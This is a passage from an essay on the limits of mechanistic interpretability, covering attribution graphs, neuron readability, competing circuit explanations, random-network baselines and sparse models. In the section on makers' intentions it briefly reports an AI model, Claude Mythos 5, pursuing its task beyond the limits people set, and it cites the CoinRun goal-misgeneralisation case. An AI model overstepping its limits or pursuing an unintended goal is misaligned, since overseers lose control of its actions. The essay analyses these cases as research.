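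Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the result of activation patching can depend on how researchers alter the input and which score they use. A figure of 87 per cent therefore describes a circuit as measured by one particular test. Self-repair makes the result harder to interpret, because the amount of repair varies from input to input. They compare this with experiments on zebra finches. A finch stops singing when researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region, but recovers its song after losing that region permanently. Sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, so its effect is a poor guide to what the silenced region does.

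Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed much the same as training continued, or in larger models, although different components carried it out. A description of the algorithm, such as "the model finds the repeated name and copies the other one", may therefore be a better explanation than an exact list of components, even though the list is easier to score.

### What an attribution graph leaves unexplained

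GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, and its researchers chose the task in advance. Anthropic's attribution graphs start from a single prompt and can trace any next token in a much larger model. Three details of how researchers build them matter here:

- Each of the sparse features that stand in for the multilayer perceptrons reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and every later one.
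- The attention patterns, meaning how strongly each head attends to each earlier position, come from a run of the original model on the prompt and stay fixed.
- Wherever the features fail to reproduce a perceptron's output, researchers add the difference as an error term.

With the attention patterns fixed, the contributions of features and error terms simply add up:

error = output of the real perceptrons − output of the features

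contribution of one feature to another = activation of the earlier feature × strength of the connection

Before pruning, the graph reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly, so it seems to pass Levine's test. But it does so only because it includes error terms, which make up for whatever the features miss and which nobody has interpreted. In the small model for which Anthropic reported this comparison, the features alone led to the same most likely next token as the full model about half the time.

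Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why a head attended to the word it came from. In the sentence about the salt, that missing explanation is the most interesting part, since the final heads get the answer right by attending to "Priya" and not to "Tom". Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers published an extension that traces attention patterns to pairs of features.

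Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues reported in 2025 that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published, such as the two paths by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, were among the successes. They tested these examples by intervening on the original model, which gives good evidence about those prompts. The one-quarter figure is a judgement by the people who built the method, and it does not mean that the graphs explain a quarter of the model's behaviour.

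Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) also raises doubts about the labels. It describes two features that become active when someone asks a model what colour grass is. Both respond to green things in computer code, and both promote words for green. Suppressing the first changes the answer from green to red, but suppressing the second has no effect. The second feature concerns green as a numerical colour code. When the researchers asked for that code instead, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

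To see whether better descriptions would help, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that mattered. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5, the model scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most activated each feature. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to. The researchers deliberately chose hard groups, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. Still, when the labels in an attribution graph come mainly from activating texts, a feature could be mislabelled, for example as the wrong kind of green, without making the graph look less convincing.

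### Ninety per cent of neurons, or 0.01 per cent of the workings

If single neurons were readable, researchers could do without the extra features and their error terms. Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that most neurons are readable. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a "pole". In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

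Better tools and newer models account for part of the difference, as does a new view of what counts as a single function. Cammarata thinks neurons develop new functions as offshoots of earlier ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Someone who saw only the final list of examples might think they were unrelated. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on the cutoffs researchers choose, and especially on whether they count weak activations. In smaller samples restricted to strong activations, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

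Cammarata's colleagues published measurements in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each layer contains many small networks, or experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers tested three claims:

- Few neurons matter at a time. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert-neuron activations on each forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent.
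- Most neurons have one role. The majority had a single role or one that far outweighed the others in its effects, although some had several unrelated roles.
- Short descriptions predict what neurons do. With a description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

They also switched neurons off and substituted activations that a language model had predicted from the descriptions. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a substitution could have repaired. This test is harder than recognising passages, because random text is easy to tell apart from, say, a passage about Colorado.

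Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, offer independent support from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to inputs that look unrelated, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" for both. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. The neurons mostly represented related concepts, so a researcher could interpret them. However, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, which means that a small group of neurons usually did not determine the answer.

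How many readable neurons an explanation would need is therefore a separate question. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports measurements on 23 open models. The test kept the strongest neurons on each token and counted how many a model needs before its loss rises by more than 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

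| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

The share of active neurons needed in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied depends on what one counts. They kept 7.8 per cent, but left untouched one expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai found that the model needs about 12 per cent when this expert is included.

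Even a small rise in loss can allow serious failures. If a model's loss is 2, a rise of 2.9 per cent is 0.058, which could mean that the correct token becomes about 6 per cent less likely everywhere, or that one token in a hundred becomes 330 times less likely while the rest stay the same. If those tokens were the ones that begin refusals, a model stripped of its weak activations would closely imitate the original on most text but be far less likely to refuse when the original would.

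Public reaction to Cammarata's essay was divided. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. These remarks date from October, so they do not address the measurements that Tigges and colleagues published three weeks later.

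Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be right, because one can know what nearly every part does and still understand very little of how the parts work together. A simple calculation shows how quickly the two can diverge. Suppose each label has a 90 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, and an explanation fails if any of its labels is wrong. Then

chance that an explanation with n neurons is right = 0.9ⁿ

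which falls below 0.01 per cent at 88 neurons. Real explanations can survive a few wrong labels, so this is far too pessimistic as an estimate, and Cammarata's 90 per cent is not a probability that a label is right. *Media Monitor* gives no calculation behind Hilton's number, which is best taken as a judgement about scale.

Levine's test depends more on how many neurons are involved and how they combine than on what share of them have labels. Readable neurons would remove one source of error, because researchers could study the network directly instead of an imitation of it. They would also answer the complaint that large models have no parts people can describe. But a researcher who could label all 286,000 neurons that Gemma 3 needs for one token would still have to show why those neurons together produce that token.

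testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another LessWrong post, proposes a simple check: does the explanation predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would? Most people can guess that a model will continue a passage about Colorado with something about Colorado. The post suggests testing descriptions on nonsense text, invented patterns and attempts to get round a model's rules, where such guesses are less likely to succeed.

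### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even an account that guaranteed the behaviour might be wrong, because Levine's test assumes that the facts an account cites are true. If two incompatible accounts both entail everything the network does, researchers cannot use the test to choose between them and need other evidence about which is correct.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first network had two inputs, A and B, and two hidden layers of three neurons each. It had learned the function XOR, whose answer is 1 when exactly one input is 1. There are several ways to compute this from simpler steps. One asks whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1, and answers 1 if both conditions hold. Another looks separately for "A without B" and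 "B without A", and answers 1 if it finds either:

| A | B | At least one | Not both | A without B | B without A | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Circuit researchers usually find the important components first and then work out what they do. Méloux and colleagues followed the same order. They tested every possible sub-network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a sub-network as a logical step, such as "and" or "or", consistent with its activations. The 85 sub-networks had an average of about 536 such interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

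Other researchers begin with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network. They test a proposed match by interchange interventions. Suppose some neurons supposedly store the value of "at least one". For the inputs 0 and 0 this value is 0, and for 0 and 1 it is 1. The researcher transplants those neurons' activations from the run on 0 and 1 into the run on 0 and 0. According to the algorithm, both conditions now hold, so the network should answer 1. The score is

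interchange accuracy = share of transplants after which the network answers as the algorithm predicts

Méloux and colleagues tested both algorithms in the table. Each achieved a perfect score, and between them they did so at 159 different placements in the network. By the field's usual standards, the network was therefore running both algorithms in many places at once.

The totals probably exaggerate the practical problem, because two sub-networks could differ by a single connection, which few people would care about. The two algorithms, however, differ in what the network works out on the way to its answer. The task is also very simple, with only four combinations of inputs (plus a little noise), so there is little behaviour to tell the candidates apart. When Zhong and colleagues compared the clock and pizza algorithms for addition, the two algorithms implied weak scores for different sums,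 so measurements could decide between them.

When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, perhaps because each neuron was then used in more computations and could be interpreted in fewer ways. That gives some hope for language models, which learn many different tasks. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output.

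### Mappings that make anything fit

A further weakness of the algorithm-first method is that the researcher decides how to translate activations into steps of the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Denis Sutter, Julian Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the translation can be as complicated as one likes, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In the paper's experiments, translations reached an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent on the task of finding the right name, even with randomly weighted language models that could not do the task at all.

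This result is possible because a flexible enough translation can itself do the computation that researchers attribute to the network. Similarly, someone could use an elaborate enough codebook to turn a list of daily temperatures into a sonnet that came from the codebook rather than the temperatures.

Researchers can avoid this by allowing only simple translations, for example by requiring each step to correspond to a direction in the activations. This restriction is reasonable, and most of the field uses it, but the conclusion then depends on assuming that networks represent things simply. If some networks don't, researchers who keep the restriction will miss what those networks compute, and dropping it will let them find whatever they were looking for.

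### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain where activity seemed related to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested so many places that some matched by chance, and it did not correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, with random weights in place of trained ones. The experimenters gave it 300 film reviews and averaged its activations over each review. They then looked for patterns in these averages that correlated with whether the review was positive. Several patterns passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, which accepts a result that chance would produce less than 5 per cent of the time. Among 200 unrelated patterns, about ten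 should pass by luck alone:

expected false findings = 200 × 0.05 = 10

A probe trained on the activations of a network with random weights also had some success at telling good film reviews from bad. Such a network has learned nothing about films, but its activations still depend on the words in the review, so a probe can learn that reviews containing "dreadful" tend to be negative.

Correcting for the number of comparisons would remove the weak correlations. In harder cases, a result easily beats chance but is no better than what the same method achieves on a random network. The paper cites studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches produced plausible results on random networks. A plausible label or a score above chance is therefore weak evidence until researchers know how often the method produces such results when there is nothing to find, though none of this shows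 that findings about trained networks are false.

### How researchers could choose between accounts

The most direct remedy is to run every method on randomised networks as well. If B of these serve as a comparison, then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + B)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The test is practical even for large models, because researchers can scramble one layer or rotate its activations without retraining anything. They can also choose a comparison that suits the claim. For instance, a partly trained copy helps show whether a circuit appeared at the same time as the skill it supposedly explains.

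*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this a low bar. Passing it shows that a finding depends on what the network learned, but many incompatible accounts could pass together. The paper therefore defines identifiability precisely. Researchers first state which questions an account should answer, such as what happens if they switch off a certain head, and which kinds of account they will consider. The error of an account is then

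error of an account = average difference between its answers and the network's

The account is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the smallest error. If several tie, researchers should report all of them. On this view, someone who believes a network really runs one particular algorithm has the most reason to care about identifiability, because the evidence has to single out that algorithm.

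How to reduce the number of ties depends on what causes them. Some arise because the method is too flexible, as with Sutter's translations, and researchers can reduce these by allowing fewer kinds of account. Others arise because the network contains several routes to the same answer, like the name movers and their backups. These require more thorough interventions, such as switching off several routes at once or transplanting activations instead of only deleting them. Testing accounts on fewer questions never reduces ties, since an account that is correct on every question is also correct on any subset.

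Neither simplicity nor sparsity picked out a single explanation of the XOR networks, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend simplicity, among other virtues, for choosing between explanations that are otherwise tied. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a quite different account. They suggest a stricter standard: an account must cover all of the network's internal states, or interventions must show that whatever it leaves out makes no difference. The name circuit would fail this standard, as would any attribution graph with large error terms.

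Insisting on a single account may also be a mistake. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists accept both. Méloux and colleagues take seriously the view that an explanation of a network needs only to predict its behaviour and help people control it. Hu and colleagues' point about stable algorithms also makes some of the disagreement less worrying. They report that separately trained sparse autoencoders may find different individual features that occupy the same larger space. Two accounts that name different features could therefore be describing the same thing at different levels of detail.

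This tolerance is reasonable when the rival accounts predict the same result for everything anyone plans to do. The two formulations of mechanics agree in every case, but accounts of a network usually agree only on the inputs and interventions that researchers have tried. Suppose a model refuses a woman's request to "blow up" a picture of her grandmother. One account attributes the refusal to the words "blow up", and another attributes it to a rule about pictures of people. Both predict the refusal, but a developer who chose the wrong one would repair the wrong thing. A request to blow up a photograph of a lighthouse would be enough to tell them apart. When a model has attacked a real computer system, researchers may have to find such a test without knowing what the rival accounts are.

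## Where the comparison fails because networks are designed and trained

Levine uses water as his example of a good explanation and pain as his example of a failed one. Neural networks came about differently from both water and brains. Water occurs naturally, and because one sample behaves much like another, chemists' account of boiling applies to all of it. Natural selection shaped brains, so a biologist can ask what part of a brain is for as well as how it works. People choose a network's architecture, objective and data, but training then produces a mechanism they did not choose.

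Because networks are designed and trained, researchers can inspect every part of a network, repeat its training and even build a version that is easier to interpret. But they also have to ask whether a part serves any purpose, a question chemists don't ask about a water molecule, and the makers' intentions can be a poor guide to what the network learned.

### Complete access

Besides seeing less than developers do, a neuroscientist cannot repeat an experiment exactly, because the brain she tests in the afternoon is no longer quite the one she tested in the morning. She deals with such variation by averaging:

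uncertainty of the average = spread of single measurements ÷ √(number of trials)

If a cell's response typically varies by 10 spikes from trial to trial, a neuroscientist needs 100 trials to know its average to within about 1 spike. A network's response to the same input doesn't vary, apart from rounding, so one trial is enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that researchers can change any part of a network at any moment and by any amount. They compare this to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will.

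Exact repetition also makes causes easier to identify. Medical researchers can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment, so they compare groups of patients. With activation patching, researchers can rerun the same network on the same input, replace only the activations they are testing, and compare the two runs. They can also measure what the rest of the network contributes on any input, which helps a circuit account meet Levine's test.

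They still have to decide what to measure. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so the number of different groups of heads that someone could switch off is

2¹⁴⁴ ≈ 2 × 10⁴³

which is far too many to try. Features are not on the printout either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that researchers have to propose them and then look for evidence, as physicists did with subatomic particles. Jonas and Kording had the same complete access to a microprocessor, and their methods still missed how it was organised.

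Even exact interventions can lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers may have strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, then find that they can alter the model's knowledge by changing a different place. Williams and colleagues argue that a part's role depends on what it contributes to the behaviour of the whole system, and they doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. If they are right, where one part ends and the next begins depends on what researchers want to explain, so more measurements will not settle it. Access to a system's parts also does not show whether it has experiences. We could record every D-valve in Levine's aliens and still not know whether they felt pain.

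### A history that researchers can rerun

Biologists who study how brains evolved can use fossils, genes and living relatives, but they cannot rerun evolution from an early mammal with one thing changed. Rerunning evolution is possible with some bacteria. Richard Lenski's laboratory has been freezing samples of evolving *E. coli* since 1988, and it can thaw an ancestor and let it evolve again. Developers can similarly restart a network's training from a checkpoint, a copy of its weights saved at one moment in training.

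Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used checkpoints to follow one rule of grammar, that an English verb agrees with its subject even when another noun stands between them, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". They studied Pythia-1b, an open model with 16 layers, and ten training runs of a smaller model, each with a different random seed.

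Pythia-1b learned subject-verb agreement early. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, it got 99 per cent of test pairs right, each consisting of a sentence with a singular subject and the same sentence with a plural one. At the end of training it got 95 per cent right. The circuit behind these scores changed more noticeably. At first, two attention heads in the last layer carried the subject's number to the position of the verb, but by step 18,000 a head two layers earlier had become the most important one. Neurons that had worked with one of the old heads gradually began working with the new one, and the circuit shrank. The three leading heads at step 2,000 were not the same three as at the end of training in any of the smaller models.

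The researchers reduced the final circuit in Pythia-1b to 18 neurons and one head. To test it, they measured the model's preference for the right verb as the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. The average preference was 3.48. Changing the subject from singular to plural, or the reverse, moved it to −3.48. Transplanting only the circuit's activations from the changed sentence moved it to −2.29, so

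sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) ÷ (3.48 + 3.48) ≈ 83%

A good circuit account of one checkpoint can therefore be wrong about a later checkpoint that behaves almost the same way. Yao and colleagues do not know why the circuit moved, but they suggest that the early circuit served as a scaffold for the later one.

It is also unclear how much of an account usually still holds after further training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights and found that the algorithm for picking the right name stayed the same while the heads that carried it out changed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports a less reassuring result for the same task in another model, OLMo-2-1B. A measure of how much the model depends on its circuit was 50 to 70 per cent for most of the main stage of training,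 but only 9 to 13 per cent after the final stage.

To find out what caused a circuit to develop, researchers have to rerun training with something changed, because watching the circuit develop does not show the cause. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes experiments that hold one part of a developing circuit at its final value and let the rest learn. In a simplified model with three interacting quantities, holding one fixed made learning faster, but the improvement still came as a sudden jump because the other two had to develop together. The researchers then applied the same method to three parts of a real induction circuit.

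*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes another such experiment. Some language models suddenly develop an internal structure for syntax and then improve at grammar. Researchers changed when the structure appeared and confirmed that it led to the improvement. Biderman and colleagues think that most circuit research is still descriptive, and that the better scientific question is why a model developed a behaviour. An answer could apply to every model the same training process would produce, not just to one set of weights.

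These experiments are cheap only for small models. A common rule of thumb is

operations for training ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Pythia-1b has about a billion weights and learned from 300 billion tokens, so training it once takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations. On a chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, that takes 1,250 hours and costs $2,500. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens would need over 3,000 times as much computation, which would cost about $8 million, and repeating the run with ten random seeds would cost about $80 million. Developers can save money by restarting from a late checkpoint, but they learn nothing about what the earlier training did. Outsiders usually have neither the checkpoints nor the training data.

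### Is a circuit for anything?

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but we say it is for pumping. Philosophers disagree about what makes this true.

Robert Cummins (1975) defines a part's function as what it contributes to some capacity of the whole that we want to explain. The heart's function is to pump because pumping helps explain how the body circulates oxygen. Larry Wright (1973) instead defines function by looking to the past: a thing's function is to do Z if it is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. Ruth Millikan's account (1984) relies on copying, so a heart's function is whatever earlier hearts did that helped their owners leave descendants with hearts. Wright and Millikan can therefore say that a damaged heart is failing at its function. It is harder for Cummins to say this, because a heart that cannot pump contributes nothing to circulation.

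Many circuits have functions in Cummins's sense, which are defined by contributions that interventions measure. Whether circuits also have functions in the historical sense depends on how closely training resembles selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) draws a parallel between the two, treating the function of a set of weights as its role in lowering the loss. Millikan's account fits this only loosely, because gradient descent adjusts a single network and nothing in it reproduces. Wright's account fits more easily, since it requires only that a part is there because of what it does.

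A simple case shows how training can meet that condition. Suppose that the loss includes a penalty of λ × w² on each weight w. Training then settles where the slope of the total loss is zero, which means that

slope of the prediction loss = −2λw

If w is positive, this slope is negative, so shrinking w would make the predictions worse. The penalty constantly pulls the weight towards zero, and the weight keeps its value only because it improves the predictions, which is very close to what Wright requires. Without the penalty, a weight that has no effect on the predictions can keep whatever value it has.

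Real training rarely settles completely. And the argument covers single weights, whereas circuit accounts describe features and connections that many weights produce together. Some of these may be by-products. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned against assuming that every trait is an adaptation. They gave the example of St Mark's in Venice, where mosaics fill the tapering spaces between the arches that support the dome. Any dome on rounded arches leaves such spaces, but the mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architect planned the spaces for them.

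Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* calculates how strongly each token directly promotes every possible next token in a one-layer model. For "IN", the strongest of these connections is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make the predictions worse. It exists because the model handles 4,096 tokens with only 256 shared channels, so the connections cannot all vary independently. Other parts of the model usually outweigh it. The researchers found helpful and harmful connections at every strength, so a strong connection isn't necessarily a useful one. The loss rose by only 0.01 when they removed the 70 per cent of connections with the least effect on the output.

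In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra thinks that researchers who study only finished networks risk inventing purposes for structures that may be left over from early training, much as the human tailbone is left over from ancestors with tails. She gives the example of Europeans who once thought a cuckoo's egg was an honour for the nesting bird, because it let her show Christian hospitality. Once people understood how the cuckoo's habit had evolved, they could see that the nesting bird was being tricked. Saphra recommends repeating any analysis on several checkpoints saved during training.

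Later work supports the warning. Biderman and colleagues cite research on neurons that respond to a single class of image. These neurons had seemed a promising way to interpret image classifiers, but they turned out to harm performance, and a further study traced them to early training. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports two attention heads that helped with a task at first but later made the model worse at it.

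A leftover can also affect behaviour after it has stopped being useful. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Every correct string in the training data had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, while every incorrect string had neither property. The researchers then tested the networks on strings with equal numbers but the wrong order, such as "))((". A few networks judged these by the first bracket alone. They cannot have used that rule on strings like those in training, because it accepts half of the incorrect ones and the networks were at least 99 per cent accurate. Other networks followed the rule for part of their training. The researchers suspect that an early circuit survived and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on strings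 like those in training. It determined the answers to the new strings only in one-layer networks trained without a penalty on large weights, which fits the calculation above.

Even if training selected part of a network for some function, it may be impossible to say which function. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recounts an objection by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If all the small, dark, flying things around a toad are flies, then selection cannot distinguish a detector of flies from a detector of small, dark, flying things. The feature behind the refusal to enlarge a photograph may have the same problem. If "blow up" always concerned bombs in the relevant training data, the training did not determine whether the feature was for detecting explosives or the phrase. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) adds that it is arguably hard to find any function in pretraining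 that is directed at the world rather than text.

A complete circuit account could explain why the chatbot refused without establishing whether the feature had malfunctioned or had done what training selected it to do. This gap does not arise with water, which is neither designed nor trained.

### What the makers intended

We can avoid such puzzles with ordinary machines by asking their makers. Someone who has never opened an alarm clock can predict when it will ring, because its makers built it to ring at the set time. Dennett calls this the design stance. It works if we know what the machine is supposed to do and the machine does it.

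The design stance is reliable for the parts of a network that people designed. For example, a researcher can know without an experiment that no attention head in a model like GPT-2 reads later tokens, because the architecture blocks it. The stance is much less reliable for what the network learned. The makers' purpose influences what it learns only through the training objective and the data, which may fit other purposes equally well.

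In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its makers did not intend. Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned the same reward in training, so anyone who predicted the agent's behaviour from its makers' purpose would often have been wrong.

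The networks that judged brackets show the same problem without rewards or a game. All trained on the same kind of examples, but some learned to count brackets and others learned to check how they nest. A developer who wanted the nesting rule and assumed the networks had learned it would have been right about only some of them, and she could not have told which from their scores on familiar strings. Li and colleagues found attention heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings, and networks with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to new ones. But when the researchers intervened on these heads, they found that some worked against the nesting rule, even though their presence predicted that the network would use it. An internal sign can therefore be a good guide to behaviour even if it isn't part of what produces that behaviour.

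Claude Mythos 5's behaviour in July 2026 may be a larger example, because the model skilfully pursued its task beyond the limits people had set. It is a less certain example than CoinRun, because nobody has shown which goal its training instilled. The model may have had the intended goal and misjudged what the test permitted.

### Building a network that is easier to read

Developers can try to train networks that are easier to explain, whereas a chemist cannot make a kind of water whose boiling is easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI trained models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only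 a few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

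One circuit closes a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. A neuron in the first layer detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer finds the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging over the text so far:

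signal = number of opening brackets ÷ number of tokens

Two opening brackets give a signal of 0.2 after 10 tokens, but only 0.02 after 100. The account therefore implies that the model will treat a long nested list as if it were not nested. The model made this mistake when tested, and the test was severe in Kästner and Crook's sense. Ordinary models of similar ability also made the mistake.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. They also had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they do not expect such models ever to match the leading ones. Barez and colleagues still list computing demands and scale as limits in their November 2026 survey. But *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports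 that researchers could interpret a substantial share of the non-zero weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

One objection is that this explains a substitute for the network people actually use. They want to know why their chatbot refused a request, and a different network may refuse for different reasons, just as the clock and pizza algorithms compute the same sums in different ways. Gao shares some of this concern. In a comment on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he calls having to train a new model a downside, but one his group accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

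Gao and colleagues respond by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge. The ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark where it should have written a double one. A second test, on a different task, had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary. Together with the mistake on long lists, they suggest that the two kinds of model sometimes work alike. The mistake is better evidence of a shared algorithm than shared success would be, because it is unusual and both models make it.

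The circuits may not even describe the sparse models correctly. Drori (2026, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*) trained similar models on simple stories and also found that they usually had smaller circuits. But the search for small circuits could find mechanisms that were not there. Drori invented a nonsense task, which was to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned it.

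In another of Drori's tests, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first person in a sentence. The search for circuits used only sentences about a man and a woman, so choosing the opposite of the second person's gender also gave the right answer. Many of the circuits it found failed completely when both people had the same gender, but the full model was still right 81 per cent of the time. The circuits were readable and accurate on the examples used to find them, but they followed a rule that the model did not. Drori blames the search method, not sparse training, and adds that freezing the removed parts at their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful circuits than setting them to zero.

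Better search methods may fix this, and the objection about substitutes doesn't apply if people use the readable network itself. A small sparse model might be good enough for a narrow job, such as deciding which messages a human should check, and its circuits would then explain the system that made the decision. Replacing a leading chatbot would be much less practical, because a sparse model would cost 100 to 1,000 times as much to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. If the ordinary model costs $8 million to train, the sparse one would cost between $800 million and $8 billion.
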